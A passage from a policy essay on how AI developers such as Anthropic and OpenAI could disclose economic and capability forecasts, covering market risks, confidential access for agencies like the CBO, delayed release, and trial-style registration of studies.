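The concern about rivals is strongest for technical evidence. If Anthropic published which methods had improved its models most, other developers could copy them. That would hurt Anthropic's business, and could speed up AI progress across the industry and give governments less time to prepare. The concern does not apply to most economic forecasts. An estimate that AI will be doing a quarter of insurance clerks' work by 2032 would not help a competitor train a better model. A forecast of the company's own future capabilities falls in between, because it reveals part of its plans.

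Companies also have reason to worry that publishing a forecast could move markets. Share prices fell in February 2026 after an obscure research firm published a fictional account of a crash, and investors would take a developer's own forecast of mass unemployment more seriously. Showing the forecast to only some people would be worse, because they could trade on it before others saw it. These risks are reasons to publish to everyone at the same time and to state the probability of each outcome. They don't justify withholding a forecast permanently, because investors may also misprice shares without it.

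Unfinished work can mislead. Journalists reported Anthropic's scenarios as predictions even though the economists had labelled them clearly, and they would probably misreport a rough internal spreadsheet too. A company should be able to correct errors before publishing, but if it can wait until no result could be misunderstood, it can postpone an inconvenient study indefinitely. A fixed deadline would allow time for corrections without letting the company decide when to publish.

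### Confidential access, delay and registration

Official forecasters could see sensitive evidence without publishing it. The US Census Bureau requires businesses to answer its economic census, and its employees face fines or prison if they disclose an individual company's answers. The Federal Reserve collects confidential data from large banks, uses it to run its own scenarios, and publishes the results. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) could do something similar with AI developers' data on usage and research. However, its founding law gives it a right to information from executive agencies, not from private companies, so developers would have to share the data voluntarily unless Congress changed the law.

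Confidential access would improve the official forecast, but readers would have to trust the agency as they now have to trust METR. They would at least need to know what the agency had requested and which requests the company had refused. METR's right to disclose redactions is a good model for this. Publishing the forecast with and without the confidential evidence would also help, by showing readers how much the evidence changed it.

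Delayed release would let outsiders check the evidence. The Federal Reserve publishes its staff's economic forecasts after about five years, when they can no longer move markets but economists can still learn from the errors. Five years is too long for AI. If progress really is twice as fast, a one-year-old method is as outdated as a two-year-old method used to be, so companies need to protect their technical secrets for less time. A company could publish an economic forecast for the 2030s after a year. To prevent quiet revisions, it could deposit a copy with an independent archive on the day it finishes the forecast.

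A delay has no effect on studies that a company abandons, so medicine also uses advance registration. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to register many drug trials and later report the results. The register made it possible to measure compliance, which has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that, of the trials due for reporting, sponsors had reported only 41 percent on time and 64 percent at all.

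OpenAI could introduce a version of this now. Applicants to the Exchange already have to submit their question, methods, milestones, and criteria for success and failure. If OpenAI published the accepted proposals, readers could later see which projects had produced a paper. Registering the in-house economists' work would be harder, because they often explore usage data before they know what they are looking for. A company could reasonably limit the register to projects with a budget or a planned publication.

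Someone also has to ask the questions that companies would rather not study. Budget offices could send every large developer the same short list of questions each year. The list would ask how much of the company's research AI does, how widely customers use its models, how often customers delegate whole tasks to them, and what the company expects each answer to be in five and ten years. Companies could answer in confidence or decline. The budget offices would publish the questions and name the companies that declined each one.
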